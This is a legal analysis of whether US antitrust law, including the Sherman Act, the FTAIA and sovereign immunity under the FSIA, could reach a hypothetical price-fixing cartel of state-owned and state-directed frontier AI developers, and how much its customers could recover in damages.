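# Can Antitrust Law Reach Collusion by State-Owned or State-Directed AI Developers?

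## The legal question and an example cartel

Antitrust law, which most of the world calls competition law, forbids rival sellers from agreeing on their prices or on how much they will sell. Legislatures wrote it mainly with private companies in mind. But governments also own companies and sometimes order private ones to restrict supply, and in those cases additional rules apply. These rules come from international law, statutes and American judges, and several can end a lawsuit before a court considers whether the sellers made a deal. Waller observes in the casebook chapter *The Role of Foreign Governments* that the United States and most other jurisdictions apply their competition law more leniently when another government has played a significant part in the restriction.

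Frontier AI companies develop the most capable AI systems of the day. Suppose an international regime decided who may build such systems, and the licence holders, some of them owned or directed by governments, agreed to keep their prices high. Whether their customers could sue, and whether they would recover any money, depends a good deal on which governments own or direct which companies, and how.

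### Cartels and Section 1 of the Sherman Act

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to stop competing on some point, usually price. They can do it directly, by setting a common price or a floor. Or each can promise to sell less than it otherwise would. With less on offer, buyers bid the price up, and the cartel gets much the same result without ever naming a figure. Every member is tempted to cheat, because whoever sells a little below the floor, or a little above the quota, takes customers from the rest. Cartels that last therefore tend to have some means of checking on their members. (A licensing regime that measured how much computing power each developer used could end up supplying one.)

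The main American prohibition on collusion is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 (*15 USC 1*). It outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade among the states "or with foreign nations." A violation is a felony. A corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists who can enforce antitrust law. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission can both bring civil cases, but only the Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and private plaintiffs can sue for themselves. Private plaintiffs who win collect treble damages, which are three times what the violation cost them.

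Section 1 applies only where there is an agreement. A developer does not violate it by raising its price on its own, or by watching a rival's price and following it. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court declined to treat such parallel behaviour as enough to show an agreement.

Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw most commercial contracts, since every contract restrains somebody. Courts therefore read it as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", studying the market to decide whether the agreement does more to promote competition or to suppress it. But a few kinds of agreement between competitors, including price fixing, output limits and market division, are illegal *per se* (in themselves). Once the plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court hears no argument that it did some good.

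In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn horizontal price fixing and output limits, meaning those agreed between competitors, "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). If nearly all such agreements do harm, a long trial to find the rare harmless one is a poor use of a court's time. Courts therefore condemn them outright. Defendants cannot argue that the price they fixed was fair, and in *United States v. Aiyer* (2022) a federal appeals court held that it would have been legal error even to consider the claimed benefits of a price-fixing scheme.

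In *NCAA*, a case about college sport, the Court applied the rule of reason instead of treating the restraints as automatically illegal, because a league cannot exist unless its members agree on the rules of the game. An AI developer would struggle to defend a price floor on that ground, because each developer can sell its own model without a promise from the others about what they will charge.

### A safety defence that failed

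AI developers could more naturally argue that competition in their industry is dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The Society had about 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade members to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices before choosing. When the government sued in 1972, the Society admitted the essential facts but argued that the rule protected safety, because engineers who had to bid against each other would cut corners and produce worse bridges and buildings. The trial court struck the rule down without deciding whether that argument was true.

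The Supreme Court agreed that the trial court did not need to decide the question. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only arguments about an agreement's effect on competition, and the Society argued that competition itself was the problem. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that many products can hurt people, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, and that an exception for dangerous goods would come close to repealing the statute. An industry that wants an exemption must ask Congress, which had already granted them to farmers' cooperatives and insurers, for example. An individual engineer could still withhold a price until he understood the job, but the engineers could not impose that choice on the whole market by agreement.

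Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist would have left open whether a profession could ever defend an ethical rule by citing a benefit other than competition, though they agreed that this rule was far too broad.

Felstead sees some room for distinguishing AI because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developer. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause in development that begins when a model fails a safety test. That seems right, but it does little to defend a price floor. In his earlier paper, Felstead considers almost this case, in which developers agree not to undercut each other so that all of them can afford safety research, and concludes that a court could still condemn the agreement *per se*. The engineers' rule was struck down even though it was not price fixing in the strict sense.

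### Three questions to keep apart

If four private American companies agreed on a price floor, the law would be fairly simple. Once governments are involved, three questions arise that even lawyers confuse. May this court hear a claim against this defendant? Does the statute cover what the defendant did? If it does, does the defendant have a defence? The distinction matters in practice because a defendant that wins on the first question may leave the case at the outset and hand over few documents, while one that relies on a defence may have to litigate for years.

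The first question involves sovereign immunity, which bars the courts of one state from hearing a case against another state unless an exception applies. In the United States, the exceptions are in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA), which also extends the immunity to any "agency or instrumentality", meaning a separate legal entity that is an organ of a foreign state or is majority-owned by one. The commercial activity exception removes the immunity for conduct of a kind that private parties engage in, if that conduct has one of several specified links to the United States. The first question also involves the political question doctrine, which keeps courts out of disputes that the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress, and comity, under which a court may decline or limit a case out of respect for another state's laws or interests.

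The second question is about the reach of antitrust law. Under the effects doctrine, competition law covers conduct abroad that has sufficient effects at home. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 (FTAIA) limits how far the Sherman Act extends to foreign commerce. The state-action doctrine exempts certain restraints adopted by U.S. states from federal antitrust law; it does not apply to foreign states. Implied immunity is an exemption that courts infer when a federal regulatory scheme clearly conflicts with antitrust law. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine lets companies lobby a government to restrict competition, although how far it protects the lobbying of foreign governments is less certain.

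Under the act of state doctrine, US courts treat a foreign government's official acts within its own territory as valid, so a claim that depends on those acts being invalid can fail. Foreign sovereign compulsion is a defence for a company whose government ordered the anticompetitive conduct.

The act of state doctrine causes the most trouble of these because it closely resembles immunity. A federal appeals court separated the two in 1981, in a trade union's suit against the oil exporters' group OPEC, and Waller reprints the opinion. Immunity concerns the court's jurisdiction, and a defendant state may claim it. Act of state is a rule of judicial caution, and a private company may invoke it even if no state is party to the case. The sorting is imperfect because the same court used the doctrine as a ground for declining to exercise its jurisdiction, which puts the doctrine closer to the first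 question than to the third.

### From absolute to restrictive immunity

Under the absolute theory of immunity, which once prevailed, a state's courts could not try another state for anything, because states are equals and an equal has no authority over an equal. The theory became harder to defend as governments went into business. A merchant who sold goods to a foreign state, or shipped them on its vessels, might be unable to sue if the state broke the contract.

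International custom later shifted to the restrictive theory, under which a state is immune for its sovereign acts but not its commercial ones. The US State Department adopted this view in the Tate Letter of 1952, but for years afterwards it kept advising courts case by case on whether a particular state deserved immunity. Congress ended that arrangement with the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA), which leaves the decision to judges. The Act includes a finding that, under international law, states are not immune from foreign courts for their commercial activities.

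It can be difficult to distinguish a government's commercial acts from its governmental ones. Courts could classify an act by its purpose or by its nature. The 1981 opinion gives the example of a government buying chairs for an embassy. The purchase is commercial by nature, but its purpose is governmental, so under the purpose test an unpaid seller could not sue. Congress chose the nature test in the FSIA, which requires courts to disregard purpose. The choice matters a great deal for AI because almost any government could say, perhaps sincerely, that its national AI developer exists for security reasons. Under the nature test, that reason is irrelevant, and the court considers whether the conduct itself is commercial.

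### The four licensees

No international licensing regime for frontier AI exists, so the following case is hypothetical. However, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for licensing at the UN Security Council in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). That same week, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

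The United Nations' current arrangements are much weaker. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two bodies that the General Assembly set up in August 2025: a scientific panel to assess evidence and a "global dialogue" to build agreement among countries. Neither grants licences. A UN committee was divided even over a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. It approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). No court has ruled on a cartel of this sort, although subscribers have sued four private AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

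Assume, then, that the regime exists and that four companies hold licences under it.

| Licensee | Ownership | Government's role | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A foreign state owns 60% directly | Majority shareholder | State-owned developer |
| B | Subsidiary of a foreign state's holding company | Owner at one remove | State-owned developer |
| C | Private | Has ordered C to observe an output quota | State-directed developer |
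| D | Private US company; the federal government holds 5% | Small shareholder | Neither |

A and B may look alike to a customer, but B has an extra company between it and the state, which can affect whether B is immune. C's order concerns output and does not set a price. D's 5% state ownership is far short of the majority that would make it a state-owned developer.

The four agree on a price floor and a cap on the capacity they sell, meaning how much use of their models they make available to customers. The example assumes that nothing in their licences requires or approves either term. This matters because, in Felstead's view, developers who hold back output to comply with a legal requirement do not violate antitrust law. The example also assumes that the plaintiffs can prove the agreement.

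Together the licensees sell $10 billion a year, $6 billion directly to buyers in the United States and $4 billion to buyers abroad. The overcharge is 10% of the price paid, so a customer who pays $100 would have paid $90 in a competitive market. The cartel's price is therefore about 11% above the competitive price. US buyers lose $600 million a year and buyers abroad lose $400 million.

The American loss, trebled, comes to $1.8 billion for each year the cartel runs. If the buyers abroad could also recover under US law, the figure would be $3 billion. The word "directly" matters because federal law generally allows damages only to those who bought from a cartel member, not to customers further down the chain. US law also makes each member of a conspiracy liable for the whole loss, whatever its share of the sales. In principle, if A and B turned out to be immune, the plaintiffs could still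 pursue C and D for the full amount.

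## Showing that the law covers an agreement made abroad

Suppose the four licensees agreed on their price floor at a meeting outside the United States, and that A, B and C run their models on computers in their home countries. A plaintiff suing in an American court has to show that the Sherman Act covers the agreement. That would have been difficult a hundred years ago. Today it is fairly easy for an American customer who bought directly from one of the four, but very hard for almost everyone else.

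### From territory to effects

The Supreme Court first took up the question in *American Banana Co. v. United Fruit Co.* (1909). The plaintiff, an Alabama company, had bought a plantation and an unfinished railway in Panama. According to its complaint, United Fruit, a New Jersey company, already controlled the banana trade and had prompted Costa Rican soldiers to seize the property. Justice Holmes was surprised to hear anyone argue that an act of Congress governed these events. Whether conduct is lawful, he wrote, depends "wholly" on the law of the place where it happens. He read the Sherman Act's ban on "every contract" in restraint of trade to mean only contracts by people subject to American legislation. It made no difference that both companies were American.

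Under that rule, a cartel could escape the Act by doing its business abroad, but the Court soon retreated from it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* post on the case traces the change through decisions of 1913 and 1917 about transport routes into the United States, and then *United States v. Sisal Sales Corp.* (1927), where the Court applied the Act to facts almost identical to those in *American Banana*. It did so because the defendants had "brought about forbidden results within the United States."

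The classic statement of the effects doctrine is *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as *Alcoa*. The Supreme Court did not have enough eligible judges to hear the case, so a federal appeals court decided it as the court of last resort. Judge Learned Hand held that the Act covers imports when the plaintiff shows both an intended effect and an actual effect on US commerce. He added that courts should not assume that Congress wanted "to punish all whom its courts can catch" for conduct with no consequences in the United States.

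The Supreme Court adopted much the same test in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs had accused insurers, some of them in London, of conspiring to restrict the liability cover that businesses could buy in the United States. The Court held that the Act applies to foreign conduct "meant to produce and did in fact produce some substantial effect" in the country. (The majority also left little room for dismissing such a case out of comity unless foreign law required the conduct, as the Transnational Litigation Blog notes, which will matter to Licensee C.)

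One practical reason to apply the law to agreements made abroad is that an export cartel's home country often has no reason to prosecute it, because foreigners pay most of the overcharge and the profits go to the home country. Judge Diane Wood made this point in *Minn-Chem v. Agrium* (2012) about Canada and Russia, whose companies sell much of the world's potash, a mineral used in fertilizer. She added that the United States exempts some of its own export cartels. A government that owns 60% of an AI developer has a further reason not to prosecute a cartel the developer joins, since it collects most of the developer's dividends.

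### How the 1982 Act works

Congress passed the FTAIA largely to reassure American exporters. They could sell jointly abroad, for example, without fear of the Sherman Act, as long as only foreign markets suffered. The drafting is notoriously awkward, and the easiest way through it is in order:

1. Domestic sales and imports stay under the ordinary Sherman Act. If an American customer buys directly from a foreign cartel member, the FTAIA adds nothing and the *Hartford Fire* test applies.
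2. All other foreign commerce falls outside the Sherman Act unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on US domestic or import commerce, or on the business of someone exporting from the United States.
3. That effect must also give rise to a Sherman Act claim, which the Supreme Court has read to mean the claim of the plaintiff who is suing.

Wood thinks lawyers are wrong to describe the treatment of imports as an exception to the FTAIA, as they often do, because the FTAIA never removed import sales from the Sherman Act's coverage. A plaintiff therefore doesn't need an exception, but must still show a substantial and intended effect in the United States. Another appeals court has suggested that it is enough for the defendants' conduct to have targeted imported goods or services. A price floor on $6 billion of sales to American customers should satisfy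 either test.

Wood's court also held that the FTAIA defines what the Sherman Act prohibits, so it belongs to the merits. This overruled the court's own decision from nine years earlier, which had treated the FTAIA as a limit on federal courts' power to hear a case. Under the new rule, the judge must generally accept the facts in the complaint as true at the outset, and a defendant that wants to use the FTAIA must raise it by the time of trial. If the FTAIA limited the court's power, the judge would have to dismiss the case whenever it became clear that the law barred the claim, even after years of litigation. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. treated the FTAIA as such a limit in 2005, but that was before the Supreme Court decisions on which Wood relied.

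### What counts as a direct effect

The potash case shows why the second step is needed. American buyers alleged that seven producers with about 71% of world output had held back supply and raised prices at least 600% between 2003 and 2008. The United States imported 5.3 million of the 6.2 million tons of potash it used in 2008. Any sale by one of these producers directly to an American buyer was plainly an import.

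The cartel also allegedly negotiated prices in Brazil, India and China first, then used them as benchmarks for American customers. In one episode, Canpotex, a joint sales company that did not sell in the United States, cut supply while Chinese buyers were negotiating. The buyers gave in to a higher price, and American prices then rose too. The legal question was whether this effect on US commerce was direct.

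The appeals courts disagree about the test for a "direct" effect. In *United States v. LSL Biotechnologies* (2004) a divided Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, required an effect that follows as an "immediate consequence" of the defendant's activity. It took the phrase from a Supreme Court decision on the FSIA, the sovereign immunity statute, which also uses the word "direct". The Justice Department preferred a looser test, "a reasonably proximate causal nexus", which roughly means the effect must not be too remote from its cause.

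Wood's court, the Seventh Circuit, sided with the Department. It reasoned that the Supreme Court, when defining "direct" for the FSIA, had refused to read "substantial" or "foreseeable" into that statute. Congress put both words into the FTAIA, so "direct" there is one part of a longer phrase, and also requiring immediacy would be stricter than the text allows. It would also leave the effects provision covering very little, since the FTAIA already leaves out straightforward imports. A defendant can answer that Congress used the same word in two statutes six years apart and presumably knew how courts might read it. The Supreme Court does not appear to have resolved the point, and plaintiffs with a choice would rather argue it in the Seventh Circuit than in the Ninth.

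For the licensees, the disagreement matters more to the capacity cap than to the price floor. The floor applies directly to American customers. If a licensee observes the cap at a foreign data centre that serves only foreign customers, the cap raises American prices only by reducing worldwide capacity. Wood accepted that kind of causal chain for potash partly because one producer's potash is as good as another's, so its price tends to be uniform worldwide. AI models differ, and their sellers may charge different prices in different countries, so the plaintiffs would probably need an economist to show that a shortage abroad raised American prices.

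### Why buyers abroad cannot sue

The third step bars the claims of most foreign customers. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (2004), vitamin makers had fixed prices around the world, and distributors from countries including Ecuador and Ukraine sued in Washington over vitamins they had bought outside the United States. American buyers had also overpaid. The foreign distributors argued that this allowed their own suit to proceed, because the FTAIA requires only that the domestic effect give rise to "a claim", and the American buyers had one.

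Justice Breyer, writing for the Court, conceded that this might be the more natural reading of the words but rejected it. The Court assumed that the harm abroad was independent of the harm in the United States. On that assumption, a buyer in the United States could sue but a buyer in Ecuador could not.

Breyer's main reason was comity. Many countries prohibit price fixing, but they disagree sharply about remedies, and few favor treble damages as strongly as the United States does. Germany, Canada and Japan filed briefs objecting that their citizens would use American courts to get around their own laws. Some of the briefs also warned that cartel members would be slower to confess to foreign authorities in exchange for leniency if a confession exposed them to treble damages in America. Breyer thought it would be too complicated for judges to weigh such concerns case by case. He also found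 no significant authority for allowing claims like these from before the FTAIA was passed in 1982, and thought Congress had meant the statute to clarify the Sherman Act's reach, or perhaps limit it, without significantly expanding it.

The Court left the distributors one argument. They argued that because vitamins are easy to ship, the cartel could keep prices high abroad only by keeping them high in America too. Otherwise traders would have bought cheap American vitamins and resold them overseas. On this theory, the American overcharge helped cause the foreign one.

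In the 2005 *Empagran* decision on remand, Judge Karen Henderson found the distributors' theory plausible but dismissed their claim. She reasoned that the theory showed at most "but-for" causation, meaning that the foreign overcharge would not have happened without the American one. The words "gives rise to" require a closer link, proximate causation, and it was the price fixing abroad that directly injured the distributors. An Eighth Circuit opinion later set out the same reasoning, and a Justice Department brief describes how another district court rejected an identical theory.

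Foreign AI customers would be tempted to repeat the argument that foreign vitamin buyers made in *Empagran*. Those buyers said the cartel could overcharge them only because it also kept American prices high, since otherwise they would have bought in the United States. Access to a model is easier to move across borders than a drum of vitamins, because a company in Ecuador might just open an American account. But that only strengthens the case for but-for causation, which the D.C. Circuit already found plausible in *Empagran*. The vitamin buyers lost because the court required proximate causation.

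A foreign plaintiff can occasionally meet the requirement. Henderson discusses *Caribbean Broadcasting* (1998), in which a radio station in the British Virgin Islands accused a rival of protecting its monopoly by misleading advertisers about how far its signal carried. American advertisers overpaid the rival, and the plaintiff lost revenue because it could not sell advertising to those same businesses, so the harm in America and the harm abroad were closely tied. If the four licensees had also shut a fifth, foreign developer out of the American market, that developer might have a similar claim.

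### The indirect purchaser rule

A plaintiff can satisfy the FTAIA and still have no right to damages. Under *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), federal law reserves damages for direct purchasers, so customers further down the chain (indirect purchasers) cannot recover them even if the direct purchaser passed on the whole overcharge.

Judge Richard Posner illustrated the reason with an example in *Motorola Mobility v. AU Optronics* (2014). A phone costs $100 to make, including a $10 screen. The factory sells it to the phone company for $120, and the company sells it to the public for $150. A cartel then raises the price of the screen to $12. If everyone passes on the $2, the public pays $152, an increase of 1.33%. But the phone company might absorb some of the increase, lose a few sales, or find that its competitors raise their prices too. Courts would have to work out these effects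 for every buyer at every level. The rule avoids this by ending the inquiry at the first sale. The direct purchaser may get a windfall, since it can recover for an overcharge that it passed on, but the cartel is still liable for the full amount.

Motorola's own case involved both this rule and the FTAIA. Motorola complained that foreign manufacturers had fixed the price of screens. It had a solid claim for the screens that went to it in the United States, which were about 1% of the total. Its foreign subsidiaries bought the other 99%. They put 42% of the total into phones that they shipped to Motorola for sale in America, and 57% into phones that they sold abroad.

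The 57% had no connection with American commerce and could not support a claim. Motorola argued that the 42% were imports. Posner disagreed because Motorola, not the cartel, had brought them into the country. He was willing to assume that the effect on American phone prices was direct. (According to the FTC's summary of its brief, the agency had challenged an earlier opinion in the same appeal for conflicting with the potash decision, and the court had withdrawn that opinion.) The claim failed at the third step because the subsidiaries had suffered the injury abroad. Motorola itself was an indirect purchaser.

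Motorola replied that it owned the subsidiaries and dictated what they paid. A footnote in *Illinois Brick* suggests that a customer who owns or controls the direct purchaser might be able to sue. Posner answered that the footnote only raises a possibility, and that a company that sets up separate foreign subsidiaries, and gets any tax advantages they bring, cannot ignore the separation when it wants treble damages. The subsidiaries could sue under foreign law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2015.

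The rule applies only to damages under federal law, so the Justice Department can still prosecute or seek an injunction, and it had already convicted AU Optronics over screens sold to the subsidiaries. Indirect purchasers can bring claims under state law, as the indirect buyers of potash did. Private plaintiffs may also seek an injunction. *The Role of Foreign Governments* recounts that when the machinists' union sued OPEC, the trial court ruled out damages on this ground but still heard the claim for an injunction.

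### AI sold as a remote service

No court appears to have decided whether access to an AI model in a foreign data centre is import commerce. An American customer sends a request abroad, a computer there processes it, and the answer comes back over the network, so no physical goods enter the United States. Licensee A could argue that it sells computing in its own country to customers who choose to connect to it.

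The plaintiffs have the better argument. Wood described the import category as covering a "good or service" sent directly into the United States with no intermediate stops, and said that foreigners who want to earn money in American markets should expect to follow American law. A company that signs up American customers, bills them and delivers answers to their screens fits that description. If a court called the service foreign, the plaintiffs could still rely on the effects provision. In *Caribbean Broadcasting*, the court found a sufficient effect on US commerce in the excessive prices that American advertisers paid to a foreign radio station broadcasting from abroad. An American customer who overpays a foreign developer is in much the same position, and the overcharge is an immediate consequence of the price floor even under the Ninth Circuit's stricter test.

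Large customers present a harder problem. An American bank might buy access under a single contract for staff in thirty countries. Its American parent is the direct purchaser, but much of the service never reaches the United States. After *Motorola*, defendants would ask for the usage records and try to exclude whatever the bank used abroad. No ruling settles how to divide such a contract. If the bank's foreign subsidiaries hold their own contracts, the facts are much closer to *Motorola*, and claims based on those purchases would probably fail.

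Plaintiffs fare even worse when the capacity is resold. Suppose a foreign cloud company buys capacity from Licensee B at the cartel price and resells it to American businesses. By Posner's reasoning, the cloud company is the importer. Neither it nor its American customers can recover damages under federal antitrust law, because *Empagran* bars the company's claim for an overcharge it paid abroad and the customers are indirect purchasers. Competition Policy International's *The FTAIA in Flux* asks whether anyone can recover in a similar case, where price-fixed components are first sold abroad.

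A reseller's case might be distinguished from Motorola's, because Motorola's subsidiaries built the screens into a different product, whereas a reseller may pass on the same service with a margin added. That would help to show a direct effect, but it would not make the American customer a direct purchaser. The customer would do better to show that the reseller was only the developer's agent and that the real contract was with the developer. If the reseller is American and buys in the United States, the right to sue belongs to the reseller, which may not want to take its main supplier to court.

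The plaintiffs might also complain that the cartel delayed new models or withheld their best capabilities. Courts have accepted similar effects. The potash producers closed mines, and Wood observed that higher prices "cannot be divorced from reductions in supply." The complaint in *Hartford Fire* was that certain insurance cover was no longer available, which is closer to a missing capability than to a high price. No court seems to have applied the FTAIA to a delayed AI model, though, and proof would be difficult because the plaintiffs would have to show that the developer could have released the model sooner, that it would have done so without the agreement, and that Americans would have bought it. Damages would be even harder to prove, because nobody paid an overcharge on a product that was not for sale. An injunction against the agreement is a more realistic aim.

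### What the plaintiffs could recover

The licensees sell $10 billion a year, $4 billion of it to buyers abroad. *Empagran* excludes those foreign sales and the $400 million the buyers overpaid on them. Licensee D's foreign sales are also excluded, even though D is American, because the FTAIA also protects American companies whose conduct harms only foreign markets.

That leaves the $600 million overcharge on sales to American buyers, or $1.8 billion a year after trebling. This figure depends heavily on assuming that all $6 billion in sales went directly to buyers in the United States. The table shows the result under three separate changes to that assumption.

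| How the $6 billion was sold | Recoverable overcharge | After trebling | Who can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directly to US buyers | $600 million | $1.8 billion | The buyers |
| $1 billion through a US reseller | $600 million | $1.8 billion | The reseller for its $100 million, direct buyers for the rest |
| $1 billion through a foreign reseller | $500 million | $1.5 billion | Direct US buyers only |
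| $1.5 billion to foreign subsidiaries of US companies | $450 million | $1.35 billion | Direct US buyers only |

These figures count only what customers overpaid. They leave out the losses of anyone who went without because of the capacity cap.

Because each conspirator is liable for the whole loss, the plaintiffs might be able to sue a licensee that sold nothing in the United States but held back capacity elsewhere. Wood thought the potash buyers were probably trying to do this with Canpotex, but she left open whether Section 1 covers a cartel member that makes no sales in the country.

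## Deciding which defendants can claim immunity

Each conspirator is liable for the whole overcharge, so Licensees A and B have a strong reason to get out of the case before anyone calculates it. Sovereign immunity is their best chance, but a company can claim it only if its tie to a government takes one of the forms the FSIA recognises. Many companies that newspapers call state-owned do not qualify.

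### The statutory definitions

In the FSIA, the term "foreign state" covers more than national governments. According to the U.S. Code's *§ 1603. Definitions*, it includes political subdivisions, such as provinces, and any agency or instrumentality, which must meet three conditions:

1. It is a legal person separate from the state.
2. It is an organ of the state or of a political subdivision, or one of these owns a majority of its shares or other ownership interest.
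3. It is not a US citizen, and it was not created under the laws of a third country.

Most disputes concern the second condition, but the third is easy to overlook. Several large Chinese technology groups have a Cayman Islands parent company, which could not be an instrumentality of China even if the Chinese government bought every share. Similarly, if Licensee A sells to American customers through a Delaware subsidiary, the subsidiary has no immunity of its own.

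Instrumentality status can help a company even if it loses its immunity. The company can move a case from state to federal court, and a judge tries the claim without a jury. A judge might therefore decide the claim against A while a jury decides the claims against C and D over the same agreement. The status also has a disadvantage. The Act protects foreign states from punitive damages but not their agencies and instrumentalities, so A could not use that provision to avoid treble damages by arguing that they are partly a punishment.

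In *United States v. Pangang Group* (2021), the Ninth Circuit set out what each side must prove. The defendant must first make a *prima facie* case that it is a foreign state, which means offering evidence that would be sufficient if unrebutted. The plaintiff must then offer evidence that an exception applies, usually the one for commercial activity. If the plaintiff does so, the defendant must show that the exception probably does not apply. A defendant that loses on immunity can appeal immediately, before trial, and the appeal can add years to the case.

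### Direct ownership on the day of the lawsuit

The Supreme Court explained what majority ownership means in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). Farm workers from Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala and Panama sued Dole and other companies in a Hawaii state court, alleging that a pesticide had injured them. Dole brought two Israeli chemical companies into the case, and they tried to move it to federal court, claiming to be instrumentalities of Israel.

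At one stage Israel owned all of Israeli Chemicals, which owned most of Dead Sea Works, which owned most of Dead Sea Bromine, which owned most of Bromine Compounds. The Court held that Dead Sea Bromine and Bromine Compounds, the two companies in the case, were not instrumentalities of Israel, because the state itself must hold a majority of a company's shares.

Justice Kennedy relied on ordinary company law. A shareholder does not own the company's property, including any shares the company holds in its subsidiaries. When Congress wants to count indirect ownership, it says so, as it has in several other statutes. The companies also argued that Israel controlled them closely, but Kennedy answered that control and ownership differ. A control test would require judges to investigate a foreign government's past dealings with every company that claimed immunity. Justices Breyer and O'Connor disagreed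 on this point and would have counted ownership through a parent company.

Lawyers have since looked for ways around *Dole*, including one based on the Act's own definitions. A company that a state owns directly is an instrumentality, and the Act defines "foreign state" to include instrumentalities. They argue that the company would therefore be a "foreign state" itself, anything it owns would be an instrumentality too, and so on down the chain. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reading in 2021. The ownership test covers only companies owned by "a foreign state or political subdivision thereof", and Congress would not have needed to add political subdivisions if "foreign state" had its wide meaning there.

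*Dole* also held that ownership is judged on the day the plaintiff files the complaint. The companies had compared their position to that of officials, who keep some immunities for what they did in office. The Court rejected the comparison because official immunity allows people to do their jobs without fear of lawsuits, whereas sovereign immunity spares a foreign state the inconvenience of being sued, as a courtesy. A state that has sold its shares no longer needs that courtesy. If A's government reduced its stake to 40% before the customers sued, A would fail the ownership test, even though the state held a majority throughout the cartel.

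### Organs of the state

A company that fails the ownership test can still qualify as an organ of the state. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the company carries on a public activity on the government's behalf. Judges weigh several factors, none decisive on its own: why the government created the company, the purpose of its activities, how independent it is, how much public money it receives, whom it employs and on what terms, and its duties and privileges under local law.

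Judge Daniel Collins discusses several examples of organs in *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (2025). One was Powerex, which sold electricity for the Canadian province of British Columbia. It offered cheap power to expanding businesses under provincial policy, negotiated with industrial companies on the province's behalf and helped make and carry out a treaty. Another organ employed only public servants and was solely responsible for refining and distributing government property. A third had regulatory powers, and people could appeal its decisions to a government agency.

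The Israeli companies in *Dole* also made this argument in the Ninth Circuit and lost. Israel had created them to exploit state-owned resources in the Dead Sea. The government approved their directors, officers and use of profits, and they sent an annual budget to its ministries. But the court thought that any majority shareholder would have much the same control, and it saw the companies as heavily regulated businesses trying to make money.

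Courts give some weight to a government's purpose under the organ test, unlike under the nature test for commercial conduct. A laboratory that employs civil servants and builds models for ministries and the armed forces would have a good claim to be an organ. A laboratory that sells subscriptions at the market price would have difficulty qualifying, even if its government calls it a national champion.

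### When a company and its state count as one

American courts normally treat a state-owned company as separate from its government. The leading case is *First National City Bank v. Banco Para El Comercio Exterior de Cuba* (1983), known as *Bancec*. A Cuban state bank sued an American bank for money due on a sugar deal, and the American bank wanted to deduct the value of its branches that Cuba had seized. The Supreme Court allowed the deduction. It upheld the general rule of separateness but recognised exceptions, including when the state controls a company so extensively that the company acts as its agent. Lawyers call such a company the state's alter ego.

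In *Helmerich & Payne International Drilling Co. v. Petroleos de Venezuela, S.A* (2025), Judge Gregory Katsas lists the factors that courts now use:

- how much economic control the government has;
- whether the profits go to the government;
- how far officials manage the company or involve themselves in its daily business;
- whether the government is the real beneficiary of what the company does;
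- whether keeping the two separate would let the state enjoy the benefits of American courts while avoiding its obligations.

Venezuela had taken an American company's drilling rigs in 2010 and handed them to PDVSA, its oil company. The trial court found that Venezuela set PDVSA's annual budget, decided its capital spending and made it keep its funds in foreign currency. That was enough to make PDVSA an alter ego. Owning a majority of the shares and appointing the board would not have been enough by themselves, as the same appeals court had held in 2000. (The drilling company sued in 2011. Fourteen years later, the appeals court was still deciding whether the case could go ahead.)

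PDVSA then used the finding to argue that if it was really Venezuela, it could not also be a separate instrumentality, and that the exception the plaintiffs relied on was narrower for states than for instrumentalities. Katsas rejected this because the *Bancec* test concerns control, while the test for distinguishing a state from its instrumentality is whether the entity's core functions are governmental or commercial. A company that sells oil under complete government control can therefore be both an instrumentality and an alter ego.

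In a cartel case, alter ego status mainly helps the plaintiffs. It gives them an argument for holding the state responsible for its company's agreements. In Katsas's court, it also removes a constitutional defence, because neither foreign states nor their alter egos can invoke the Fifth Amendment to argue that they have too little connection with the United States.

### Criminal prosecutions

Price fixing is a felony, so the Justice Department could also prosecute the licensees. Immunity works quite differently in a criminal prosecution because of a case about a Turkish bank.

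In 2019 the department charged Halkbank with helping Iran evade American sanctions by laundering billions of dollars in oil and gas proceeds. The bank argued that the FSIA gave it absolute immunity from prosecution. In *Turkiye Halk Bankasi A. S. v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not apply to criminal cases. The Act refers to civil actions, complaints and litigants, and does not mention crime. The Court thought it implausible that Congress had ended all prosecutions of state-owned companies with one sentence in a statute about civil suits. Any immunity from prosecution would have to come from the common law, the older body of rules made by judges, and the Court sent the case back for the appeals court to consider whether those rules protected the bank.

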